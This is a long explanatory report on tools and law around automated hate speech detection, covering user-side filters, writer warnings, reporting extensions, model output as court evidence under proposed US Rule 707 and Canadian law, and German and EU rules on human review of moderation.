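Cost is also a weaker objection to human review of appeals than to human review of every post. Meta removed 4 million accounts over child exploitation in 2025, or about 11,000 a day. If all those users had appealed, about 230 reviewers working eight-hour days could have spent ten minutes on each case.

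## Browser tools for people who receive abuse

An imperfect classifier does less damage when it filters posts in one person's browser than when it removes them from a platform for everyone. If the browser filter hides a post by mistake, other people can still read it, and the user can usually get it back. Developers have built or proposed tools that hide abuse from the reader, warn the writer, collect and report posts, or show a victim which law a post may break. Mistakes do more damage when a tool's output leads to an accusation against someone.

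### Hiding posts from one reader

*Entwicklung eines Browser-Plugins zur nutzerseitigen Filtration von Hate Speech in sozialen Netzwerken*, Schröder's 2020 bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, describes a Firefox extension for Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. The extension checks for new posts about once a second and sends each one to Perspective API. The user sets a threshold for each Perspective score with a slider, and the extension marks any post that exceeds at least one threshold.

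Users can choose a red frame, faded text, a warning icon or a notice that replaces the text. Only the notice hides the post, and a red frame may draw attention to it. Schröder wanted the extension both to protect users and to make them more aware of hate speech, and these aims can conflict. Twelve testers rated the results on a scale from −3 to +3. They liked the range of settings (2.6) and reported paying closer attention to posts (1.8), but they hardly felt any safer (0.2).

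### Treating abuse like spam

Email providers solved a similar problem by moving spam to a separate folder. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* proposes that social media companies do the same with abuse, an idea the journalist Sarah Jeong explored in a 2015 book. PEN America, a free-expression group, developed the proposal with Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public.

A filter would check incoming comments, replies and direct messages, and move suspected abuse to a dashboard that only the recipient can see. The recipient could blur the messages, ignore them, or ask a trusted friend to go through them. From the dashboard, either of them could restore a harmless message, report an abusive one or block its sender. The recipient could also adjust how strict the filter is. *Digital Harassment*, the Consumer Reports edition of the same report, also recommends flagging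 particularly dangerous content and helping users document abuse.

Abuse is harder to filter than spam. Spam accounts often post nothing but spam, but in a study of abusive Reddit accounts cited by PEN America, only 2.9% of the accounts' comments were toxic, so blocking every such account would hide a lot of ordinary conversation. People also disagree about what counts as abuse. In another study, participants disagreed about the toxicity of 85% of the comments they rated. This disagreement makes detection harder, but it is also a good reason to let people set their own thresholds.

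Some abuse does harm even if its target never sees it. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, contrasts a personal insult, which a filter can neutralise, with the publication of someone's private information. In Ethiopia, hiding the posts about Meareg Amare from him would have left his address visible to everyone else. PEN America therefore wants personal filters to supplement platforms' moderation, not replace it.

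Parts of the proposal already exist. In spring 2025, Instagram hid offensive comments by default, YouTube could hold suspicious comments until a channel's owner approved them, and Twitch let streamers choose among four levels of filtering. Twitch told PEN America that 80% of channels used its filtering tools, up from 20% in 2022. But no major platform gave every user one place to review everything the filters had caught.

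### What activists wanted from Instagram

Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026), in *Take the Power Back*, asked people who had experienced hate speech to design such a filter for Instagram. They call the approach "screen-based". A "screen" here is a part of the app, such as the comments or the home feed, and no software reads the phone's display. The researchers asked where users wanted controls and what those controls should do. The tool was imaginary, and participants were told not to worry about technical feasibility.

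The participants were activists in Germany, many of them involved in left-wing or LGBTQIA+ causes. They took a three-round Delphi survey, in which people see the group's earlier answers and can reconsider their own. Fifty-eight people completed the first round, and 40 completed all three.

In the first round, participants rated nine parts of the app and three suggested features: a word filter, a topic filter, and a choice of what happens to detected hate speech. They could also propose features, which the researchers added to later rounds. In the final round, participants divided a fixed number of points among the features for each part of the app, so they could not rate every feature as important.

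| Part of Instagram | Important | Highly important | Three highest-ranked features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 100% | 77.5% | Choice of response; word filter; changing the filter's decisions |
| Comments on own posts | 92.5% | 75.0% | Choice of response; filter by user; changing the filter's decisions |
| Home feed | 87.5% | 37.5% | Distinguishing hate from counter-speech; choice of response; word filter |
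| Reels (short videos) | 87.5% | 27.5% | Choice of response; control over when videos play; a "safe space" mode |
| Direct messages | 85.0% | 67.5% | Choice of response; distinguishing hate from counter-speech; detecting patterns such as repeated harassment |

"Choice of response" means the user decides whether the filter removes a post, blurs it, covers it with a warning or moves it to a "review later" folder. Participants ranked it first everywhere except the home feed. They also wanted to be able to reverse the filter's decisions in comments. These preferences suit an unreliable classifier because users can recover anything it wrongly hides.

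Participants favoured word filters for comments, where they often knew what abuse to expect. In the home feed and Reels, where they could not predict what would appear, they gave more weight to automatic features. One participant pointed out that Reels start playing without a preview. The top request for the home feed was to distinguish hatred from posts that argue against it, but classifiers have often failed at this task.

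Participants also worried about the work involved. Some thought that separate settings for individual posts or accounts would be too complicated, and two pointed out that they could not select the accounts in advance.

The rankings show what this group wanted but don't test whether the filter would protect them. The researchers had suggested the winning feature in the first round, which may have given it an advantage, though participants ranked some of their own ideas above the researchers' topic filter. People who disliked the idea of personal filters may also have been more likely to drop out. Luther and colleagues and PEN America both cite an earlier survey of 984 American adults, in which only 52% preferred personal controls to platform-wide moderation.

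### Warning the writer

A tool can also try to stop abuse before anyone sends it. VOA's *Hate Speech Plugin Gives Internet Trolls a Chance to Pause* (2016) describes Hate Speech Blocker, a Chrome extension that won a London hackathon that October. As the user typed, it checked words against Hatebase, a database of derogatory terms from different countries. If it found a match, it displayed an explanation of why the term might be hateful, but the user could still post it.

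A false positive briefly irritates the writer. The larger problem is that the extension protects other people only if potential abusers install it. Twitter avoided this problem by building a similar prompt into its service. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation which found that users deleted 9% of the tweets that triggered the prompt and revised 22%.

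Warner and colleagues explored what could go wrong if a phone's keyboard gave such warnings in every app. In the winter of 2021–22, they held design workshops with 18 people: five researchers who study how people use technology, four experts on online abuse, five volunteer or professional moderators, and four people who had sent harmful messages and regretted it. The participants discussed real examples of abuse and sketched designs for an imaginary keyboard with a toxicity detector.

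They expected warnings to help people who did not realise a phrase was hurtful or who were typing in anger. They were much less optimistic about people who wanted to cause harm. One moderator imagined a contest over "who can be the most hateful with a percentage score", and another expected people to share screenshots of their results. An abuser could also take a high score as reassurance that a message would hurt, and use a warning to see which insult or stereotype to develop further.

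Other users might try to lower the score. If a platform moderated posts with the same model the keyboard uses, an abuser could reword a threat until the warning disappeared and then post it. Warner and colleagues suggest showing a simple warning instead of a percentage, and calling a message "inappropriate" instead of "toxic". This would make the contest less fun, but users could still test one wording after another.

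The workshops identified plausible kinds of misuse, but nobody used the keyboard, so the workshops cannot show how common such misuse would be. Twitter's results are better evidence that some writers reconsider, although they do not show what the most determined abusers did.

### Collecting and reporting posts

*How artificial intelligence can detect hate speech*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, introduces a browser extension for reporting hate speech, misinformation and other manipulation in Slovak. KInIT wanted the reports as training data because Slovak had no established hate speech dataset. KInIT does not describe sending them to Facebook or the police, so reporting a threat through the extension may not lead anyone to remove the post or investigate its author.

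Other tools help victims keep their own records. In 2022 the Thomson Reuters Foundation launched TRFilter, which let journalists find and save abuse on Twitter, and mute or block accounts in bulk. A saved copy can be useful if the author later deletes the post.

Groups can also misuse reporting tools to silence people. Warner and colleagues cite activists who used Instagram's reporting tool to get porn performers' accounts closed, and political groups that used Facebook's to get rivals' posts removed. An extension that made reporting easier would help such campaigns as well as victims. The risk may be greater now that Meta relies more on user reports to remove hateful conduct.

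The number of reports is a poor guide to whether they are genuine. Sixty-two people correctly reported the Irish comment with monkey emojis, but an organised group could easily produce as many reports of a harmless post. A platform can use the count to decide which posts to check first, but it should not remove a post only because many people reported it.

False reports can also corrupt a model. If a group reports its opponents' posts as hate speech and developers train on those reports without checking them, the model may learn to flag the opponents' ordinary vocabulary. One moderator in the keyboard workshops feared the opposite, that hateful communities would mark real abuse as harmless. PEN America's plan has a similar weakness, because users' decisions about quarantined posts are meant to help improve moderation for everyone. Training a separate model for each user or community would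 contain the damage, but it would also let a racist forum teach its own model to accept racism.

### Telling a victim which law applies

Suppose a Muslim woman in Alberta shares a photo of her mosque, and a stranger replies, "Your kind are vermin. I'm going to burn your house down." She pastes the reply into the legal add-on that Luo and colleagues proposed, which prompts a language model to check it against each legal definition.

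The reply does not mention Muslims. Without the photo, the model cannot identify whom "your kind" refers to, so it may return "no". In the 2023 experiments, the prompt asked for an explanation only when the answer was yes. If the add-on used the same prompt, the woman would see only "no" and might give up on a valid complaint, not knowing that describing the photo could change the result.

The add-on could mislead a user even when it correctly finds no hate speech in a message. The eleven definitions in the 2023 project cover hate speech, while Canada's Criminal Code deals with threats in a separate section. The add-on could therefore answer "no" to a threatening message that the user should take to the police immediately.

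A wrong "yes" causes different problems. The add-on might tell her that the stranger had advocated genocide, an error GPT-4 made with a post demeaning women. If she repeated this to the police, they might take the rest of her complaint less seriously. If another user received a wrong "yes" about a post that was only rude, they could report its author without grounds or publicly accuse them of a crime. A report to a platform can also have legal effects in Europe, which a later section explains.

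Suppose 100 people each ask about one post and one law, and 20 of the posts break that law. At the error rates estimated earlier for GPT-4, the add-on would correctly answer "yes" for about 14 of those 20 posts and wrongly answer "no" to the other six people, who have valid complaints. It would also wrongly answer "yes" for four lawful posts. Most of the "yes" answers would be right, because people would ask mainly about posts that had already upset them. The number of wrong accusations could be higher, since lawful abuse is harder to classify than ordinary conversation.

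The same errors would matter much less in a quarantine filter. The six missed posts would reach their targets, as they would have without the filter. The four wrongly hidden posts would stay unread in a folder until someone opened it. The main exception is a credible threat that the filter hides and the recipient never sees, so dangerous messages need a separate alert.

A legal add-on would be safer if it never answered with just "no". It could save the post with its date and surrounding conversation, list laws that might apply, including those on threats and harassment, and direct the user to a lawyer or support group.

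### Privacy and access to platforms

A tool has to read a post to judge it. The Hamburg extension sends posts to Google's servers, possibly including posts shared only among friends. A keyboard could read private messages in every app, even encrypted ones, before the user sends them. The legal add-on could pass a victim's name or address to the company that runs the model. Running the model on the user's own device avoids sending this data to a company. Some open models already run on a good gaming computer, but many people do not own one.

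Third-party tools also depend on the platforms. Block Party, launched in 2021, moved Twitter mentions from strangers and other suspect accounts to "lockout folders" that users or their helpers could check later. After Twitter, by then called X, changed the terms and price of access to its data, neither Block Party's filter nor TRFilter could work as designed.

Browser extensions can read a web page without the platform's permission, but changes to the page can break them. Schröder's extension finds posts by the labels in each site's code, so if Facebook changed those labels, the extension could stop finding posts without warning the user. It also cannot filter what people see in Instagram's phone app.

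### Which tools still work in 2026

| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Hamburg extension | Current status unclear; it relies on Perspective API, which closes on 31 December 2026 |
| Hate Speech Blocker | Current status unclear |
| KInIT's reporting extension | Current status unclear |
| Legal add-on | A proposal, not a working product |
| Block Party's Twitter filter and TRFilter | No longer working as designed by spring 2025 |
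| Filters built into Instagram, YouTube and Twitch | Working in spring 2025 |

The Hamburg extension was not in Mozilla's add-on store when Schröder tested it, so the testers had to install it temporarily, and Firefox removes temporary extensions when it restarts. Block Party still had a product in 2025, but it helped people tighten their privacy settings instead of filtering abuse. For most people, the filters in a platform's own settings are probably the easiest to find and use, although the platform decides what those filters can do and how long to keep them.

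## Model output as evidence in court

Someone who reports a hateful post to the police might want to attach a model's classification of the post along with a copy. Luo and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such output could "perhaps" serve as evidence. No court appears to have admitted a hate speech classifier's output as proof that a post was unlawful in any reported case. But an American committee of judges and lawyers has spent three years working on how courts should treat AI output in general, and its drafts indicate the standards a classifier's output would have to meet.

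### What a hate speech case has to prove

Suppose prosecutors in Alberta charge a man with wilfully promoting hatred after someone using his Facebook account wrote, "Vermin. Time to clear them out," under a news story about a mosque. The prosecution has to prove several things, and a classifier can help with very few of them.

| What the prosecution must prove | Usual evidence | What a classifier's output could add |
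|---|---|---|
| He wrote the comment | Account records, his devices, witnesses | Nothing |
| The comment was about Muslims | The news story, the other comments, local usage | Some help, if the model received the context |
| He intended to promote hatred | His other posts, private messages, what he told the police | Very little |
| The comment meets the legal test | None; the judge or jury applies the law to the facts | An opinion about the verdict |

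If the news story was about rats in the mosque's basement, the comment may be about rats. A juror who read the story would see this immediately, but a model given only the comment would lack the context needed to detect it.

Intent is even harder to establish. In *R v Keegstra* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a person wilfully promotes hatred only if they mean to do so or foresee that hatred is almost certain to result. A classifier gives the same six words the same score whether they came from a man who wanted his neighbours to hate Muslims or from one who thought he was making a joke about pest control.

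The judge or jury must decide whether the comment meets the legal test, because that decision amounts to deciding the case. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 704 allows experts to give opinions on many of the issues a jury must decide, but in a criminal trial they may not say whether the defendant had the required mental state. American courts also generally exclude testimony that only states a legal conclusion. An output such as "violates section 319: yes" is a legal conclusion, and it also implies an opinion on the defendant's mental state because wilfulness is part of that offence. A judge can also give reasons for a ruling that a higher court can review, whereas a score includes no reasons.

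In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hate speech, so a classifier's output would more likely come up in a prosecution for threats or as evidence that a crime had a racist motive. Those cases raise the same questions about authorship, context and intent.

Proving who wrote a post also means proving that the post is genuine, and a screenshot is easy to fake. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 American judges who answered a survey had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake (a convincing AI forgery). The Canadian Judicial Council issued updated guidelines on AI and digital evidence in October 2026, according to Mach's *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (2026). The guidelines are not binding and rely on existing tools such as authentication and cross-examination,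 as the lawyer Kyla Lee explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026). They also warn that someone may dismiss a genuine post as a fake. A hate speech classifier cannot help with either problem, because it would give a forged post the same score as a real one.

### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side calling an expert witness to show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* standard, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision that required judges to keep unreliable science away from juries.

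An expert who relies on AI has to meet this standard. But suppose a police officer pastes the mosque comment into a model and brings a printout of the answer to court. The officer is not an expert and offers no opinion. Rule 702 is then "not clearly applicable", according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence.

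The other rules offer little protection. The hearsay rule excludes many out-of-court statements because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. It fits model output poorly, because nobody can cross-examine a model even in court. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but this is a test of authenticity with a low threshold. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, from the Texas Law Review, notes that the committee does not want courts to judge AI evidence under that rule.

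The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The published draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. Such evidence would have to pass Rule 702's four tests. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

### From publication to redraft

In May 2025, the committee recommended publishing the rule, as its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) records. The Standing Committee, which supervises the committee, agreed in June. According to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer, the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The committee held two hearings in January.

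The minutes of the May meeting, which Furman attached to his report, record 59 written comments by the deadline. Of these, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend any action for now and to study a new version first.

The new version is much better suited to a hate speech case. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything a machine generates, and it drops the exception for simple instruments. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which plainly includes a hate speech classifier.

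The side offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, and the committee's explanatory note gives the example of convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The other side must also get reasonable notice to give it a fair chance to respond.

This draft was a compromise between two others the committee considered. One would always have required an expert, but only to persuade the judge to admit the evidence. The other would also have required an expert at trial. Under the compromise, an expert could satisfy the judge beforehand, and the jury could then see the model's output with no witness for the lawyers to question about it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, understood the wording to allow the expert to submit a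 written statement instead of testifying. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. Such a warning is a weak substitute for cross-examination, particularly if the output is a precise-looking number.

The committee planned to discuss the redraft with technical experts and practising lawyers at its next meeting, on 15 October 2026 in Boston. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from LCJ, a group of civil defence lawyers, describes the meeting's purpose as finding out whether the draft rules on AI output and deepfakes are necessary at all. No vote on Rule 707 from that meeting appears to be public. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because of disagreement over how to define AI. Before the meeting,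 Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. For now, federal judges must apply the existing rules to a classifier's output.

### The dispute over the rule

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants a stricter rule that would always require an expert for AI output that calls for specialised knowledge. Its testimony, in the committee's *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), draws on a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a faulty facial recognition result. Lawyers asked a police analyst who ran such searches whether the software displayed a confidence score. He replied, "There's a number beneath the photos." He assumed this was the confidence score but had never known what it was called. An officer who printed a hate speech score might know equally little about it.

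The ACLU also warns about vendors' accuracy figures. The maker of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, advertised 97% accuracy but counted every alert as correct unless a police customer reported an error. A platform would make the same mistake if it counted every removal that nobody appealed as correct. Chicago's inspector general found that 90.9% of ShotSpotter alerts there led police to no gun-related incident. Some of those alerts may have been real shots that left no trace, but the finding does not support a figure of 97%.

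The American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers for injured people, asked the committee to pause and redraft. In its *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), it objects that the published version could require reliability hearings for surveillance video, location data and the electronic logs of lorries, which courts now routinely admit. The association would accept a rule aimed at machine learning, but it doubts that such systems can meet the tests if even their developers cannot explain how they work. The redraft addresses much of the first complaint by covering only AI. In response to the second, it provides that judges should usually exclude output nobody can explain, unless an expert can show from validation studies that errors are rare.

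The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise law centre, wanted the committee to reject the draft. Its *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that "more likely than not" is too low a standard when there is no expert to cross-examine. It proposes requiring "clear and convincing evidence" that the program is reliable, preferably from an expert. This would make careless use of AI harder, but the same output would face a higher standard without an expert on the stand than with one, which is the kind of split the committee wanted to avoid. The choice may not matter much for hate speech classifiers, since they would struggle to meet even the lower standard.

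Dozens of comments criticised the published draft as too broad, too early or likely to cause a lot of litigation over side issues, according to Lexvisio (2026). The Justice Department told the committee in May that it would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative said that judges could already demand an expert under their general powers over trials, and that the problem had yet to appear in court. Roth answered the related fear that the rule would invite AI evidence without experts by saying that "the status quo already allows this," as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

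Accounts differ on how often AI output is offered in court without an expert. One witness searched case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions this way (US Courts, 2026). But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Both may be right, because most criminal cases end in guilty pleas and leave no written ruling on the evidence. The witness's search also did not cover older kinds of classifier, so it is only indirect evidence that there have been no such cases involving hate speech.

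Owens distinguished between copying a phone's contents and feeding them to an AI tool that infers relationships between people. The copy may not need an expert, but a court should apply the reliability tests to the inference. By the same reasoning, a saved copy of the mosque comment is ordinary evidence once someone proves it is genuine, but the court should apply those tests to the label "hate speech" because it is an inference.

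### A hate speech classifier under the four tests

**Would a model's label help the jury?** Jurors can read "Vermin. Time to clear them out" for themselves. The label shows only how the model classified those words. A label could more plausibly help with coded language, such as the juice box emoji that some users post to mock Jews. But a human expert on antisemitic codes could explain the emoji, give examples, answer questions and leave the verdict to the jury.

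**Does it rest on sufficient facts or data?** Under the committee's note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case. A model trained mostly on American tweets may misclassify a Facebook comment from Alberta. The training labels must also reflect current law, and those that predate Canada's July 2026 amendments may be out of date. With a commercial language model, people outside the company may be unable to check either point. William Carlucci, a defence lawyer, told the committee that handing over all the training materials would be impractical because there are too many of them and they are confidential. A Minnesota law journal's *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objects that judges would have to assess the reliability of data they cannot inspect.

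The input matters as well as the training data. If the officer left out the news story, the output is not based on sufficient facts, even if the model is good.

To judge whether the method is reliable, a court would want a known error rate from conditions like those in the case. Of the results in earlier sections, von Cossel's test of GPT-4o with a decision tree for German incitement law comes closest to providing a usable one. GPT-4o caught eight of nine violations and wrongly flagged five of 93 other posts. With so few posts, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 12%, and the true recall could be as low as 52%. A defence lawyer would also point out that only one legal expert had supplied the correct answers.

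More data would narrow those ranges, but it would not settle what counts as a correct answer. Developers can test facial recognition against photos of people whose identity they know, but they have no comparable set of known answers for hate speech. The panel of three in the study by Korre and colleagues often disagreed about which posts were prosecutable. An "error rate" measured against one such panel partly reflects disagreement with those particular people. Final court judgments would be a better standard, but they cover few posts, mostly ones that prosecutors considered serious.

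**Was the method applied reliably to this post?** In its note, the committee asks what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. For a language model, this requires a record of the exact version, instructions, input and settings. Small changes to these can change the output, as the earlier tests with swapped answer letters and irrelevant statutes showed. If the company has since replaced the model, the defence may be unable to run the test again.

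The model's own explanation would not fill this gap, since GPT-4's explanations were unreliable in the 2023 experiments. A fluent paragraph about section 319 would also need checking, and it could make a jury trust the label more than the test results justify.

On current evidence, a hate speech label would therefore probably fail Rule 707 as redrafted. A well-validated future model might pass the tests on data and method, but its label would still be an opinion on a text that jurors can read for themselves. The rule would also apply to a defendant who wanted to show the jury a low score. GPT-4 missed about a third of the violations in the 2023 test where it had to identify which definition each post broke, so a model's failure to flag a post is poor evidence of innocence.

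A score can still be relevant if a banned user sues a platform. To explain why it acted, the platform might show that its software had scored a post at 0.97. It would not need to prove that the post was hateful, because the score would be part of the history of the dispute. It would need more evidence if it wanted the court to accept the score as correct.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance of guilt

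Suppose the model gives the mosque comment a score of 0.9. Even a calibrated score depends on the base rate of violations, and there is no reliable figure for that rate among posts that reach court. Complainants, police and prosecutors have all helped select these posts, so violations should be much more common among them than on Facebook.

Forensic scientists often avoid this problem by reporting a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result supports one explanation over another. For a flag from a classifier, it is

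likelihood ratio = recall / false positive rate

Von Cossel's figures for GPT-4o give a likelihood ratio of (8/9) / (5/93), or about 16.5, so a flag multiplies the odds that a post is a violation by 16.5. If the odds were even before the flag, the probability of a violation rises to 94%. If only one post in 100 was a violation, it rises to 14%. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because the starting odds differ.

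Even this calculation does not work properly for a jury, because it assumes that the flag adds new information. The model produced its score from the same words the jurors have read. If they find the word "vermin" damning, and then hear that a model also flagged the comment as hateful, they may count the word as evidence twice. A fingerprint does not have this problem, because it gives jurors information they could not get from reading the post.

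Finally, the score concerns at most one part of the case. Suppose it really did mean a 90% chance that the comment meets the legal definition. The prosecution would still have to show that the defendant wrote it and had the required intent:

chance of guilt = P(he wrote it) × P(he had the intent, if he wrote it) × P(the comment meets the definition, if both are true)

Multiplying probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9 gives about 68%. Criminal courts require proof of every element beyond reasonable doubt instead of multiplying probabilities, and a 90% chance on a single element would arguably leave such a doubt. If courts convicted 100 people on evidence that was right 90% of the time, about ten of those convicted would be innocent.

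### Canadian law on expert evidence

The 2023 proposal used Canadian statutes, and Canadian courts have their own test for expert evidence. Under *R v Mohan*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision, the evidence must be relevant and necessary, no other rule may exclude it, and it must come from a properly qualified expert. "Necessary" means the expert supplies something outside the ordinary knowledge of the judge or jury. A hate speech label has trouble meeting the American requirement that expert evidence help the jury, and it has more trouble meeting the Canadian test because necessity is a higher bar than helpfulness.

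A model would also fail to qualify as an expert witness. In *White Burgess* (2015), the Supreme Court held that experts owe the court a duty to be fair, objective and non-partisan, and must be able and willing to carry it out. Software cannot accept a duty or answer questions under oath. Someone who understands the model's training and errors would have to testify about it. Even if the evidence met all the threshold requirements, the judge would still weigh its benefits against the risk of confusing the jury or wasting time.

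*R v J-LJ* (2000) suggests how a court might reason about a tool that works well elsewhere. A psychiatrist had relied partly on a test of sexual response to suggest that the accused was unlikely to have committed the offence. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this evidence. It accepted that the test could be useful in therapy but did not consider it reliable enough for a trial. Likewise, a model can be good enough to rank posts for a moderator to review but still be unfit to help convict someone.

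Model output has better prospects as evidence in complaints under provincial human rights codes. Four of the eleven definitions in the 2023 dataset come from such codes, where the test is a statement's likely effect rather than its author's intent. The standard of proof is also lower, and British Columbia's tribunal may accept evidence that a court would exclude. A complainant could probably submit a model's output to the tribunal, but a tribunal member can read the post too, and would have good reason to give the output little weight.

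### Sorting reports in Germany

German authorities could use this software for the more modest task of deciding which reports of online hatred to read first. Several German states fund or run centres that collect these reports. Anyone can submit a post to the centre in Hesse, HessenGegenHetze, which opened in January 2020. Staff assess each post and pass it to specialist prosecutors or the federal police if they think it may be criminal. They have to read many posts that turn out to be lawful, so a tool that found the likely crimes first would help.

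The DeTox project at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences studied this task with the state's cybersecurity centre. In 2022, its researchers published a dataset of just over 10,000 German social media comments from the first half of 2021. Six annotators labelled the comments in twelve categories, including toxicity, type of discrimination and whether a comment might be criminally relevant. About half the comments came from connected conversations, so a model could learn from the context as well as from the comment.

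The label "criminally relevant" means that a lawyer should look at the comment, not that its author is guilty. If the software applies the label wrongly, a staff member spends a few minutes reviewing the comment. Prosecutors then make their own decision, and if a case reaches court, the evidence is the comment, not the label.

Missed crimes are the greater danger. The four open models that Gnadt and colleagues tested on insult and defamation missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant tweets. If a centre received 1,000 reports, 130 of them criminally relevant, and discarded every report such a model didn't flag, it would lose 34 to 74 of the relevant ones. The people who sent those reports might conclude that the authorities saw nothing wrong. The centre can avoid this by using the model's scores only to decide the order in which staff read reports, as long as they eventually read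 them all.

Police could use a model in the same way to search a suspect's old posts for evidence of intent. Suppose the man in Alberta had written 40,000 comments and a model picked out 50 about Muslims. The prosecution could offer those 50 comments as evidence without asking the court to trust the model's labels. But the defence would need access to the other 39,950, because the model may have missed comments in which he defended his Muslim neighbours.

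## European and British law on human review

In 2017 Germany passed a law that gave large platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts, although prosecutors can take months to decide whether a post is a crime. Short deadlines encourage platforms to use software to moderate posts, while other European rules limit what software may decide without human review.

### Germany's 24-hour rule

The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. From January 2018, a network that received a complaint had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours and other unlawful content generally within seven days. The authorities could fine a company up to €50 million if its complaints system did not meet these requirements.

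Critics expected excessive removal because the law penalised leaving unlawful posts up but not taking lawful ones down. Under the rule from the first section, a platform that considers the two errors equally bad removes posts with more than a 50% chance of being violations. If the risk of a fine makes a miss four times as bad for the platform as a wrongful removal, the threshold drops to 20%, and the platform will remove many posts that are probably lawful. But the law fined platforms for systematic failures, not single mistakes, so the pressure on any one decision was probably weaker.

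The networks' first reports, for January to June 2018, suggest that they left up most of the posts people complained about. Facebook removed 362 of 1,704 reported posts (21%), and YouTube about 27% of roughly 215,000. However, Facebook counted only complaints made through a special form, and in 2019 the authorities fined it €2 million for the incomplete report.

Later research has not settled the dispute. The Future of Free Speech found that nearly all deleted comments in its German sample were lawful, but it could not tell who had deleted them. Jiménez Durán and colleagues linked the law to fewer hate crimes against refugees, a benefit even if some lawful posts also disappeared.

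A 2021 amendment to Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) let users have a removal reconsidered by someone who had not made the original decision. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

### The Digital Services Act, from notice to outside review

Suppose the woman who described being called a slur on a bus had posted her story on Facebook in Ireland, and another user had reported it as illegal hate speech. Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires every hosting service to accept such notices. If a notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the platform counts as knowing about the post and can lose its liability protection if it leaves the post up. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* describes a similar risk for platforms that ignore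 reports.

Removal is therefore the safer choice for the platform, which may automate the decision if it tells the person who sent the notice. Meta states in its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that people review all Article 16 notices except duplicates, which get the same decision as the original notice.

If Facebook removes a user's post, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act entitles the user to a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or rule Facebook says the user broke and disclose whether software found the post or made the decision. The Act does not require a person to take part at this stage, so a model can remove the post or ban the account by itself.

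She then has six months to complain to Facebook under Article 20, and Facebook can no longer rely on software alone. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, suitably qualified employees must supervise a platform's decisions on complaints. The rule does not set a minimum time for the review, require a different reviewer or stop the platform from showing the reviewer the AI model's verdict.

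Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must do this twice a year, with separate figures for each official EU language.

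Firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are generally exempt from the rules on handling complaints, settling disputes out of court and publishing error rates. They still have to accept notices and give reasons. A small company's forum could therefore let one model suspend the woman and another reject her complaint without breaking Article 20. The exemption reduces paperwork for small firms, but it also means that users of the forums least able to test a model have no guarantee of human review.

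### How much platforms automate and how often they reverse themselves

Since September 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has published platforms' statements of reasons in a database. The Commission counts 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over six months, and 43% of the decisions they cover were fully automated. That percentage is almost useless for understanding speech enforcement because, as Maynard points out in *DSA statements of reasons*, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of statements, and almost all of its statements concern product listings.

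Meta's report on Facebook has separate figures for hateful conduct in the EU, for January to June 2025:

| Action | Total | Automated | Complaints | Reversed after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed for hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 22,804 (12% of complaints) |
| Posts demoted for hateful conduct | 48,115 | 99.9% | 9,516 | 4,358 (46%) |
| All posts removed | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 786,034 (35%) |
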